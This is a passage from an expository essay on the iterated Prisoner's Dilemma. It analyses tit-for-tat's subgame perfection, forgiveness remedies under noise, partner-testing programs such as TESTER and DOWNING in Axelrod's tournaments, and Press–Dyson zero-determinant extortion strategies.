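When δ is high enough, nobody in a population of tit-for-tat players can gain by switching to another rule. A population of unconditional defectors is stable in the same sense, but a small group of tit-for-tat players can invade it. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other and 9 from a defector, while defectors earn 10 from each other. The group therefore does better than the defectors if more than 1 in 21 of its matches (about 5%) are between its own members. A small group of defectors cannot invade a tit-for-tat population, because they earn 10 from each other and 14 from tit-for-tat players, who earn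 30 among themselves. Grim trigger players would do just as well as tit-for-tat players against defectors.

### Would a player really retaliate?

Grim trigger is subgame-perfect, so once somebody has defected, neither player can gain by abandoning the punishment alone. Tit-for-tat is generally not subgame-perfect. Suppose both players use it, but A breaks the rule and defects once. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They then swap moves every round, exploiting each other in turn forever. At δ = 0.9, B would earn 26.3 points from this. By ignoring A's defection, B would restore cooperation at once and earn 30, so B should not retaliate.

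B faces the same choice between alternation and steady cooperation that a partner faces before defecting. The threat deters if δ is above 2/3, but B would then rather not carry it out, and below 2/3 B would carry it out but it doesn't deter. Both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3, which Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* describes as an unrealistic knife edge.

With the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect even at δ = 2/3. After a round in which both players have defected, two tit-for-tat players defect for ever, which is worth 3 points to each. A player who cooperated once would instead get 0, then 5, then 0 and so on, which is worth 6. In *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) derived the conditions tit-for-tat must meet to be subgame perfect, which imply that T + S = R + P. Here the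 two sums are 5 and 4, so no value of δ will work. They also proved that small changes in δ destroy any subgame-perfect equilibrium in which one player's moves depend only on the partner's past moves, unless both players always defect.

A player using tit-for-tat ignores their own past moves, so they respond to a punishment they have earned as if it were a new offence. Van Damme's penance avoids this problem by having the offender accept the punishment without retaliating, but the offender must then remember who defected first.

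How much this matters depends on who is playing. A program will retaliate whether or not doing so benefits it, and its partner can count on that. A person who works out the consequences may be tempted to let the defection go, and a partner who foresees this has less to fear. The endless alternation is also a practical danger because a single misread move can start it. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a program would misperceive its partner's last move, and tit-for-tat still won. This suggests that tit-for-tat can do well in a mixed field of programs despite occasional errors, but it doesn't help two tit-for-tat players who are already alternating defections.

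### When both players know the last round

Doubt about the partner can make tit-for-tat worth playing even in a game of known length. In the model that Kreps and colleagues used to show this, player B thinks there is a small probability ε that player A can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise A is an ordinary rational player. Future points count as much as present ones, and both players know the number of rounds. The argument then runs as follows:

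1. If A ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, B knows that A is an ordinary player. Backward induction takes over, and both defect for the rest of the game.
2. B has the option of cooperating until A defects, and then defecting for good. With n rounds left, and no defection by B in the round before, this earns 3 points in every round if A is a tit-for-tat player. If not, B loses at most 1 point compared with mutual defection. On average B gains at least 2εn − 1 points over mutual defection, and this grows with n.
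3. An ordinary A can share in the gain by playing tit-for-tat too, because tit-for-tat never leaves a player more than 5 points behind.
4. A therefore has a choice between collecting 5 points once, followed by mutual defection, and protecting a future that is worth more the longer the game has to run. As long as more than 6/ε + 2 rounds remain, A does better to imitate tit-for-tat.
5. During those rounds B learns nothing about A, since both kinds of A make the same moves. B does know that A will answer a defection with a defection. This limits how often B can profitably defect, and the limit depends on ε but not on the length of the game.

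If ε is 10%, A imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain. If ε is 1%, A does so whenever more than 602 remain. Kreps and colleagues say that these bounds are loose, so cooperation can last closer to the end. Because the limit on defection stays fixed, defection takes up a smaller share of the game as the game gets longer.

Suppose B knows that A is an ordinary player, but A isn't sure that B knows. A still has a reason to keep imitating a tit-for-tat player, and B has a reason to act convinced, because both earn more that way.

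In the tit-for-tat model, every sequential equilibrium (one in which each move is optimal given beliefs that fit the earlier play) includes cooperation if the game is long enough. In the second model, each player suspects that the other may simply prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. Long cooperation is then possible, but there are also equilibria without it.

Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it seems to predict behaviour well.

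In the model, a player who meets a stranger has a reason to play tit-for-tat even without being committed to it, provided the stranger thinks that players committed to tit-for-tat exist. The model gives less reason to choose tit-for-tat over grim trigger, because the stranger would have much the same incentive to cooperate with a possible grim player.

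## The case for forgiveness

Tit-for-tat's successes came almost entirely in games where players made the moves they intended and saw each other's moves correctly. In other settings, players make mistakes and misread each other. A supplier often can't tell whether a payment is late because the buyer defected or because the bank made a mistake, and a supplier playing tit-for-tat retaliates in both cases.

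### How one mistake echoes

Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C | D |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

The players alternate from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a round. Only another mistake can end the pattern, and it is as likely to make things worse as better. Both players return to cooperation if the one due to defect cooperates by mistake, but both defect in every round from then on if the one due to cooperate defects.

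To find the long-run average, follow a single move. A's move in round 1 determines B's in round 2, which determines A's in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 1 starts a separate chain. Suppose that each copy comes out wrong with a small probability ε, whether the player meant to cooperate or defect. After n copies, a chain that began with cooperation still carries it with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2, which falls towards 1/2. In the long run each chain is as likely to carry D as C, so the four possible outcomes of a round are equally likely and each player averages

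(T + R + P + S)/4 = (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25.

This result doesn't depend on the error rate, which affects only how soon the average reaches it. That is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, could show that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance. The loss is small in a short game. With one mistake in every hundred moves, two tit-for-tat players average 2.90 points a round at δ = 0.9, and 2.46 over a match of 200 rounds.

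If mistakes can only turn cooperation into defection, the outcome is worse, because a chain that has switched to D never switches back and the average payoff falls towards 1. Something close to this happened in Axelrod's first tournament. JOSS, one of the programs, played tit-for-tat but also defected after 10% of its partner's cooperative moves. In the match that Axelrod prints, JOSS's first extra defection, on move 6, started an echo. Another on move 25 started a second echo, and both programs defected on every move after that. Tit-for-tat scored 236 and JOSS 241, when each could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout. JOSS's extra defections were part of its design rather than mistakes, but tit-for-tat responds to both in the same way.

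### Four remedies

*Tit for two tats* ignores an isolated defection, so a single slip doesn't start a cycle of retaliation. But a partner can defect every second round without being punished, averaging 4 points a round while the forgiving player averages 1.5.

*Generous tit-for-tat* forgives at random. After a defection it cooperates with some probability q and retaliates otherwise, so the partner can't count on any particular defection going unpunished. How large can q safely be? In a long game, two conditions limit it:

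- A partner who defects once gains T − R immediately. In the next round it cooperates and faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it R − S. The defection doesn't pay if (1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3.
- A partner who always defects earns qT + (1 − q)P a round. This is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2.

The smaller of the two, 1/3, is the greatest safe forgiveness if future points are worth as much as present ones. At δ = 0.9, retaliation counts for a little less, so the limit falls to about 26%. At δ = 2/3 it reaches zero, because ordinary tit-for-tat is then only just severe enough to deter defection.

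With q = 1/3, the victim of a slip retaliates with probability 2/3, the offender answers that retaliation with probability 2/3, and so on. One slip therefore causes 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2 further defections on average, instead of an endless series. Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation. This is true in the sense that a partner gains no points by defecting. But a generous player still does worse than tit-for-tat against an unconditional defector, averaging 2/3 of a point a round instead of 1.

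When moves can vary in size, a player can get the same effect without randomising by making each retaliation smaller than the offence. Axelrod cites a proposal that NATO should respond automatically to a Soviet mobilisation, but move only one American division for every three Soviet ones. If both sides retaliate this way, each response is smaller than the last and the escalation dies out.

*Contrite tit-for-tat* makes the player who made the mistake responsible for restoring cooperation. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates once, and A accepts this and keeps cooperating because its own defection came first. Both cooperate again in the round after the retaliation. This is the idea behind van Damme's penance, with a punishment of one round. An unconditional defector can exploit a contrite player only in the first round, because a contrite player accepts only retaliation it has provoked.

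But A has to know that it slipped. If A cooperated and B misread the move, B's retaliation looks unprovoked to A, who then retaliates, and the echo starts. Contrition also ends only the echoes that the contrite player started. When an ordinary tit-for-tat partner slips, the contrite player retaliates, and the partner treats the retaliation as a new offence.

*Win-stay, lose-shift*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund championed in 1993, needs no record of who was at fault. Suppose both players use it and A defects by mistake. A earns 5 and so defects again, while B earns 0 and so switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so they switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

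The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is its response to persistent defection. Against an unconditional defector it cooperates and earns 0, switches to defection and earns 1, then switches back to cooperation, so the defector exploits it every other round. The defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 per round, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Because the 5 comes before the 1, however, with these payoffs the defector's discounted total is higher than a cooperator's at every δ below 1. At δ = 0.9 it earns 31.1 points, against 30 for cooperating throughout.

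The table compares the rules in a very long game. The third column assumes that 1% of moves come out wrong and that players know when their own move did. The last two columns assume no mistakes.

| Rule | Effect of one slip between two copies | Average against a copy | Average against an unconditional defector | Most a partner can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Endless alternation | 2.25 | 1 | 3 |
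| Tit for two tats | None | 2.99 | 1 | 4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | Two further defections on average | 2.97 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 2.98 | 1 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

All four remedies recover nearly all the payoff that tit-for-tat loses to noise. They differ mainly in how much they give away to a partner who isn't trying to cooperate. Contrition looks best on these figures, but it depends most heavily on an assumption about the noise.

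### Tournaments with noise

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament of the noisy game. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The rules that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

This seems to contradict Axelrod's rerun of his first tournament, which tit-for-tat won even though programs misread 1% of moves. The opposing programs probably explain the difference. Entrants had written them for a game without mistakes, and many were less forgiving than tit-for-tat. According to Axelrod, misperceptions caused tit-for-tat a lot of trouble too, but another misperception could often end an echo of retaliation, whereas the less forgiving programs escaped these echoes less often.

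*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, ecological simulation and theory to compare three of the remedies. Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective when the others had adapted. This fits how the two rules work. An unadapted partner won't correct its own mistakes, so the other player has to forgive them, whereas two contrite players each correct their own and don't need generosity. Win-stay, lose-shift (which they call Pavlov) was not robust.

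### Which rules survive

In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund ran an ecological simulation like Axelrod's, but with random errors. The philosopher Patrick Grim reports that generous tit-for-tat eventually won, rather than tit-for-tat.

Forgiveness also matters when the players take turns to move. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied all 26 deterministic rules that need at most two internal states, including grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. They used the donation game, a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and 5% of moves were mistakes.

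The rule called Forgiver responds to a defection by defecting once, then cooperates again whatever the partner did in the meantime. When cooperating gives the partner 3 points and takes 1 from the player (b = 3, c = 1), perfect cooperation would earn 200 points. Two Forgivers earn 174.8, two tit-for-tat players 104.5, and two grim players 28.1. Win-stay, lose-shift earns only 106.5 with a copy of itself, because it can't correct mistakes when players take turns. It recovers quickly only when both players move at once.

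Zagorsky and colleagues then let the rules compete from 10,000 random starting mixtures. Nearly every population ended as all unconditional defectors, all grim trigger, or a cooperative mixture in which Forgiver was the most common rule.

| Benefit b (cost c = 1) | Unconditional defector | Grim trigger | Forgiver's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
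| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

Grim trigger wins most often when cooperation is worth little. In an endless game, unconditional defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers if b/c exceeds (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε). This threshold is about 2.05 when 1% of moves go wrong, 2.28 at 5% and 2.61 at 10%. Noise makes forgiveness necessary, but it also lets defectors gain more from it, so cooperation must be worth more before this much forgiveness is safe.

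In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) prove a result that is not limited to a fixed list of rules. They assume that rules with above-average payoffs spread, and they ask which rules, once common, can repel an invasion. A rule has a *uniformly large basin of attraction* if it can repel invasions up to some fixed size by any combination of other rules, however patient the players are, provided mistakes are rare enough. They prove that no unforgiving rule, including grim trigger and unconditional defection, has this property.

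To see why, take a population of grim trigger players and add a few newcomers who play the same way, except that after a breakdown they cooperate once more and continue if their partner does too. The two rules differ only after a mistake. From then on, the newcomers play as grim trigger does at the start of a game, and the grim players defect unconditionally. At δ = 0.9, the newcomers therefore do better once they make up more than 1 in 17 of the population, the same threshold as for grim trigger against unconditional defection in a new game. More patient players lose more by never returning to cooperation, so the threshold falls to 1 in 197 at δ = 0.99 and approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

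Dal Bó and Pujals also prove that win-stay, lose-shift has a uniformly large basin. But the proof can't apply to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting against the rule scores slightly more than cooperating with it. They add that experiments have found little support for the rule. Their result against unforgiving rules is more useful here, though it concerns very patient players and is of little help in analyzing a game of ten rounds.

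### Remembering more than one round

A player with a longer memory can distinguish an isolated slip from a habit. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, calculated how much forgiveness this allows. In an endlessly repeated donation game, they looked for rules that never defect first and leave a partner nothing to gain by defecting.

With one round of memory, a player may forgive a defection with a probability of at most 1 − c/b. (Both limits on q reduce to this in the donation game.) With two rounds of memory, the conditions are:

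- If the partner defected in both rounds, cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/b.
- If the partner defected in only one of them, cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders.

When b = 3 and c = 1, the limits are 2/3 after two defections and 5/6 after one. Tit for two tats exceeds the second limit however large the benefit, because it always cooperates after a single defection.

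Glynatsi and colleagues give a general formula for rules that only count the partner's defections over the last n rounds. Each defection in memory must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). A longer memory spreads the punishment over more rounds but doesn't allow more forgiveness overall. The minimum reduction shrinks as n grows, but the defection also stays in memory for n rounds, so the expected number of retaliations at that minimum is still n × c/(nb) = c/b. This is exactly enough to cancel the gain from defecting, because the offender saves c by defecting and loses b each time the player retaliates.

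In one set of simulations, longer memory raised the average rate of cooperation when rules could depend on the order of the partner's moves, but not when they could only count them.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated larger populations in which rules could depend on both players' moves. Populations of 1,000 players, 1% of whom tried a random new rule each generation, evolved full cooperation even in donation games where the cost is close to the benefit. The successful rules with two rounds of memory were nice and could correct mistakes. One round of memory was also enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 100 players, cooperation often failed.

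### Forgiveness invites exploitation

The main objection to forgiveness is that somebody will take advantage of it, and Axelrod's two tournaments show how quickly this can happen. In his report on the first, Axelrod pointed out that tit for two tats would have won, and concluded that even experts had undervalued forgiveness. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith then entered the rule in the second, where it came 24th with an average of 407.8 points, 27 fewer than tit-for-tat.

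TESTER, a program written to exploit forgiving rules, defected every other move if its partner didn't retaliate. Tit for two tats never retaliated, and it scored about 225 points fewer against TESTER than tit-for-tat did. It also lost 56 points against the more cautious TRANQUILIZER. Over 63 matches, these losses average only 4 or 5 points each. But in Axelrod's formula for predicting a program's overall score, both programs represent broader types, and the two types together account for about 21 of the 27 points. The advice to forgive was right for the first tournament's field, but it partly undermined itself when people acted on it.

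Something similar happens in simulated evolution. When nearly everyone cooperates, players have few defections to punish, so a rule that forgives too much earns about as much as one that forgives the right amount. The population can then drift towards leniency until defectors can spread. Nowak finds that cooperation typically collapses in this way. In larger populations, a steady supply of new rules keeps the players diverse and slows the drift.

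More generally, *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* proves that when players can't observe each other perfectly, they face a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. It also shows that noise can help certain nice rules.

Defenders of forgiveness can reply that the objection applies more to forgiveness that is certain than to forgiveness in general. TESTER could exploit tit for two tats because every isolated defection went unpunished. Against generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability q = 1/3, alternating between defection and cooperation earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round, no more than steady cooperation. This is a good reply for partners who work out which moves score best or learn it in time. It doesn't help against partners who defect regardless, and a player who meets a stranger may face either kind.

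### How much to forgive

Axelrod concludes that the best level of forgiveness depends on whether endless retaliation or exploitation is the greater danger. To put rough numbers on this, suppose that a player must choose between tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, that every partner is either a tit-for-tat player or an unconditional defector, and that 1% of moves come out wrong.

In a very long game, generosity raises the player's average payoff against a tit-for-tat partner from 2.25 to 2.92, a gain of 0.67, and lowers it against a defector by about 0.33. Generosity is therefore the better choice unless more than two-thirds of partners are defectors. At δ = 0.9, a typical game ends before an echo can do much harm, so generosity gains only about 0.04 a round against tit-for-tat. It loses about 0.29 a round against a defector, so it is the better choice only if fewer than about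 13% of partners are defectors.

The player also needs to know the error rate. If only one move in a thousand goes wrong, the gain at δ = 0.9 is about a tenth as large, and 1.5% defectors in the population are enough to cancel it. The error rate matters much less in a very long game, because even rare mistakes eventually bring two tit-for-tat players down to 2.25. However, *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that high error rates progressively remove the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation, including for rules with longer memories.

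A player who knows what kind of mistakes to expect may be able to avoid the trade-off. If both players nearly always know when one of them has defected by mistake, contrition restores cooperation without letting defectors exploit it. If most mistakes are misreadings of the other player's move, only some form of generosity will restore cooperation.

The share of exploiters is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, partly because it depends on how players behave. In a long game, a player who forgives defections more often than the limit of 1/3 gives every partner who notices a reason to exploit them, while a player who forgives less often is exploited only by partners who ignore their own interests.

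## The case for testing the partner

The case for testing is that a player should defect to find out whether the partner forgives too much, rather than wait for the partner to test the player. Waiting doesn't reveal this, because nice partners, which never defect first, all make the same moves until the player defects. Against an unconditional cooperator, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and the forgiving rules all give up 2 points a round compared with always defecting, or 400 points over 200 rounds.

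The loss from testing can also be small. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and accepts the retaliation loses just one point, which looks like little to give up to find out whether 400 points are available.

### When a test pays

A tester defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the partner also cooperates in round 2, the tester assumes the partner always cooperates and defects from round 3 on. If the partner defects in round 2, the tester cooperates in round 3 and copies the partner's previous move from round 4 on.

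Our own calculation below ignores noise and discounting. It compares the tester's total over N rounds with the 3N points that steady cooperation would have earned.

| Partner | Tester's payoffs | Total | Compared with 3N | If N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 5, 3, then 5 a round | 5N − 2 | +2(N − 1) | +18 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5, 0, then 3 a round | 3N − 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grim trigger | 5, 0, 0, then 1 a round | N + 2 | −2(N − 1) | −18 |
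| Two-strikes grim trigger | 5, 3, 5, then 1 a round | N + 10 | −2(N − 5) | −10 |

Leave the last row aside for a moment. If a is the share of unconditional cooperators among the possible partners, t the share of tit-for-tat players and g the share of grim players, the test gains 2(N − 1)a − t − 2(N − 1)g on average. It pays only if

a > g + t/(2(N − 1)).

In a long game, tit-for-tat players hardly affect whether a test is worthwhile. If there are no grim players, a test is worthwhile over ten rounds when more than 1 partner in 19 is an unconditional cooperator, and over 200 rounds when more than 1 in 399 is. These low thresholds are the strongest argument for testing. But each grim player cancels the gain from one unconditional cooperator, however long the game lasts, so if 10% of partners are grim, more than 10% must be unconditional cooperators for a test to be worthwhile.

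This one-for-one exchange depends on the payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator gains the player T − R = 2 a round, and a player who loses a partner's cooperation loses R − P = 2 a round. If T were 4 instead of 5, the loss from each grim player would cancel the gain from about two cooperators in a long game. Discounting changes little. At δ = 0.9, the first three entries in the last column become +18.2, −0.7 and −17.7.

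Unconditional defectors don't change the rule much either. The sensible comparison is with a tit-for-tat player, who collects N − 1 points against them, while the tester collects N − 2. The defectors' share can be added to t.

The two-strikes grim player is more troublesome because it ignores the first defection, so in round 2 it looks exactly like an unconditional cooperator. The tester then defects again in round 3, which is the second strike, and earns 1 point a round from round 4 on. In a ten-round game where 20% of possible partners are unconditional cooperators, 10% are grim players and 70% play tit-for-tat, the test gains 1.1 points on average. If a quarter of those apparent cooperators are really two-strikes players, the test loses 0.3 points on average.

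A more careful tester could go back to cooperating after each defection that the partner tolerates, and then decide whether to risk another. But however many defections the partner has tolerated, the next one could set off the punishment. Each defection gains 2 points at once but, if it sets off the punishment, loses at least 2 in every remaining round. With 50 rounds left, one more defection is worthwhile on its own only if the chance of setting off the punishment is below 2%.

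A generous tit-for-tat partner can mislead the tester too. With probability 1/3 it forgives the test, and the tester mistakes it for an unconditional cooperator and defects for ever. From round 4 the tester then averages 2.33 points a round instead of 3, and so loses about 127 points over 200 rounds. The tester could avoid this mistake by continuing to watch its partner and returning to cooperation when the retaliation starts. This would not help against a grim partner, which never cooperates again after a defection.

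Testers also do badly against each other. Two players using this rule both defect in round 1 and both cooperate in round 2. Each concludes that the other never retaliates, and both defect from round 3 on. Over ten rounds each earns 12 points, whereas a tit-for-tat player would earn 29 against the same tester. A better rule would treat the partner's defection in round 1 as a warning. Even so, if many people act on the argument for testing, testers should expect to meet each other more often.

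### Programs that tested

Several entrants to Axelrod's tournaments had the same idea. The most sophisticated was Leslie Downing, whose program DOWNING kept a running estimate of two probabilities: that the partner would cooperate after DOWNING had cooperated (p), and that it would cooperate after DOWNING had defected (q). It then chose whatever would earn most in the long run if the estimates were right. With the payoffs used here, the averages per round are:

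- always cooperating: 3p
- always defecting: 1 + 4q
- alternating: (1 + 4p + 3q)/2

Before it had any evidence, DOWNING put both probabilities at 0.5. Cooperating then appeared to be worth 1.5 points a round, alternating 2.25 and defecting 3, so the program defected. It had still seen no reply when it chose its second move, so it defected again. The two defections did yield information, but by then many partners had begun to punish it. A grim partner retaliated permanently, which made the program's pessimistic starting belief true.

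DOWNING finished tenth of fifteen. The original code for the first tournament has not survived, but the open-source library Axelrod-Python has a reconstruction from the published descriptions, and in Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod’s First Tournament* DOWNING comes tenth again. (Tit-for-tat comes only fourth there, so the reconstruction is a loose check at best.)

According to Axelrod, DOWNING would have won by a large margin if it had started by assuming that its partners were responsive. This counts against testing, because that version would have modelled its partners without testing the nice ones. It would have started by expecting a partner to cooperate after it cooperated (p = 1) and defect after it defected (q = 0). Cooperation would then have appeared to be worth 3 a round and defection 1, so the program would have cooperated. A nice partner would have cooperated in return, leaving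 p at 1 and giving the program no reason to defect. It would therefore never have discovered an unconditional cooperator.

Three entrants to the second tournament submitted versions of this improved program, and TESTER exploited all of them. TESTER, David Gladstein's entry, defected on the first move. If the partner ever defected, it apologised by cooperating and played tit-for-tat from then on. Otherwise it cooperated on the second and third moves and then defected every other move. After the revised DOWNING programs cooperated, TESTER cooperated slightly more than half the time, so they calculated that they should keep cooperating. Under the formulas, if a program takes q to be 0, cooperation beats alternation whenever p is above 1/2, and a program that never defects gets no evidence that its value for q is wrong. TESTER would have apologised if a revised DOWNING program had defected on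 the second move. Tit-for-tat did defect then, because it retaliates without any model of its partner.

A player who never defects can badly misjudge its partner, so the complaint has some merit. But the revised programs lacked a response to provocation, and a player can have one without ever defecting first.

JOSS, which played tit-for-tat but defected after 10% of its partner's cooperative moves, gambled more crudely because it made no use of what its defections revealed. Against an unconditional cooperator, it would average 3.2 points a round, or 40 points more over 200 rounds than steady mutual cooperation would earn. Against tit-for-tat, it scored 241 to its partner's 236, which was 359 points less than steady cooperation would have earned. JOSS would need to meet about nine unconditional cooperators to make up for one such partner.

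Axelrod thinks that entrants like Johann Joss stopped the analysis too early. They saw that a defection gains points at once and that the partner may punish it, but they overlooked that their own program would respond to the punishment with another defection. The partner would then return that defection too, so the program was in effect punishing itself for its original one. TESTER avoids this by apologising. Its first three moves against tit-for-tat are the same as the tester's in the calculation above, and it loses the same single point.

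TESTER gains only about half of the extra points it could take from an unconditional cooperator, averaging roughly 4 points a round. Its losses against a single grim partner therefore cancel its gains from about two cooperators. It finished 46th of 63.

Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER was subtler and did better, finishing 27th. It cooperated for the first one or two dozen moves if the partner did, then defected once. If the partner kept cooperating, TRANQUILIZER defected more often. But as long as its average score stayed at 2.25 points or above, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds.

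In the worked example, waiting to test makes the break-even condition slightly harder to meet. A test in round m gains 2(N − m) against an unconditional cooperator and loses 2(N − m) against grim trigger. Delay shrinks both amounts equally, while the one point lost to tit-for-tat stays the same. Waiting therefore helps only if it changes how the partner responds. Some partners may overlook a defection after twenty rounds of cooperation that they would have punished in the first round, and Axelrod describes TRANQUILIZER as an attempt to lull them into overlooking it.

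Both programs exploited easygoing rules, but neither outscored tit-for-tat against even a third of the field. Axelrod explains that their partners often punished them so much that they would have done better by simply cooperating.

A recent rerun softens this verdict slightly. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for the second tournament working again and ran the whole contest 25,000 times. The entry that originally came 46th rose to 36th, one of the two largest changes in the table, but stayed in the lower half. HARRINGTON, the only program in the original top fifteen that was not nice, rose from eighth to fifth and won 2.3% of the runs, so exploitation can win this tournament, though very rarely.

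Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and nearly all the rest went to Otto Borufsen's program. That program plays much like tit-for-tat, with some provision for escaping cycles of retaliation, but every 25 moves it checks how often the partner has cooperated. If the partner looks random or highly uncooperative, the program switches to defection. The check doesn't provoke the partner, and it can identify partners who aren't worth cooperating with, but it cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a conditional one.

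### Extortion

A player tests partners to find out which ones it can exploit. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes rules a player can use to try to exploit any partner without first identifying the partner's strategy. The rules depend only on the last round, yet they fix the relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does.

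An *extortionate* rule makes the player's surplus a fixed multiple of the partner's, where surplus means the average score above P. With an extortion factor of 3 and the usual payoffs,

(player's average − 1) = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

One rule that achieves this cooperates with the probabilities in the last column below.

| Last round (player, partner) | Player's surplus − 3 × partner's surplus | Chance of cooperating next |
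|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 (about 85%) |
| C, D | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 (about 27%) |
| D, D | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, and named the family *zero-determinant strategies* because the proof makes a certain determinant zero. An appendix to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof that needs only addition. If the player's cooperation counts as 1 and its defection as 0, then after mutual cooperation the expected value of its next move is 11/13, a fall of 2/13, or 4/26. After a round in which the partner exploited the player, the value falls by 1/2, or 13/26. After a round in which the player exploited the partner, it rises by 7/26, and after mutual defection it doesn't change. In each case the change is 1/26 of the number in the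 middle column.

These rises and falls must almost cancel over a whole match, because the value starts and ends between 0 and 1. The expected average of the middle column therefore cannot differ from zero by more than 26/N, which is 0.13 points over 200 rounds and zero in an endless game. An average of zero is equivalent to the relation above.

The partner can still choose how large both scores are. If it always defects, both players end up with 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 in the long run, and the extortioner averages 3.73 while the partner averages 1.91. That is the most the partner can get against an extortioner that never changes its strategy. The extortioner gains three points for every point the partner gains, but the partner would score less by refusing to cooperate. A higher factor brings the extortioner's best score closer to 4.33,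 but it also lowers the partner's best score towards 1, where the partner gains nothing by cooperating.

Another zero-determinant rule gives its partner an average of exactly 2 points a round, whatever the partner does. It cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation or after exploiting its partner, with probability 1/3 after mutual defection, and never after its partner has exploited it. A player can fix a partner's average anywhere between 1 and 3 points in this way, but cannot fix its own. Tit-for-tat is also a zero-determinant rule, the extortionate one with a factor of 1, which makes the two players' averages equal.

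### Who gives in

Press and Dyson's case for extortion assumes a partner who keeps changing its rule in small steps, always to raise its own score, without considering what the other player is trying to do. In their numerical trials, such a partner always ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner. A partner who realises that the extortioner might change its mind can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, until the extortioner asks for less. This turns the game into an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Press and Dyson point out that refusal is useless if the extortioner has fixed its rule and will not reconsider it.

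Most of the partners in the earlier sections neither adapt nor negotiate. Tit-for-tat always gets the same long-run average as its partner, and equal averages satisfy the extortioner's relation only if both are 1. The match therefore settles into mutual defection. Shulman (2012) makes this point in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* while criticizing the excitement over the discovery. Grim trigger also holds the extortioner to 1.

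In a very long game against partners with fixed rules, the extortioner above scores 0.73 of a point a round more than steady cooperation would against an unconditional cooperator, and 2 points a round less against tit-for-tat or grim trigger. It does better overall only if more than 73% of partners are unconditional cooperators. The tester loses one point to a tit-for-tat partner and then cooperates with it. Extortion is therefore a poor substitute for a test unless many partners learn to give in.

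Extortioners also fare badly with each other. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero. As an extortionate rule spreads, it meets itself more often and scores less. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in simulations that extortion did well only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer, where getting ahead of one particular rival matters more than scoring well overall. In larger populations, extortioners helped to displace defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift and similar rules then replaced the extortioners. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) likewise finds that selection replaces extortioners with *generous* zero-determinant rules, which take the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation instead of the larger share of the surplus.

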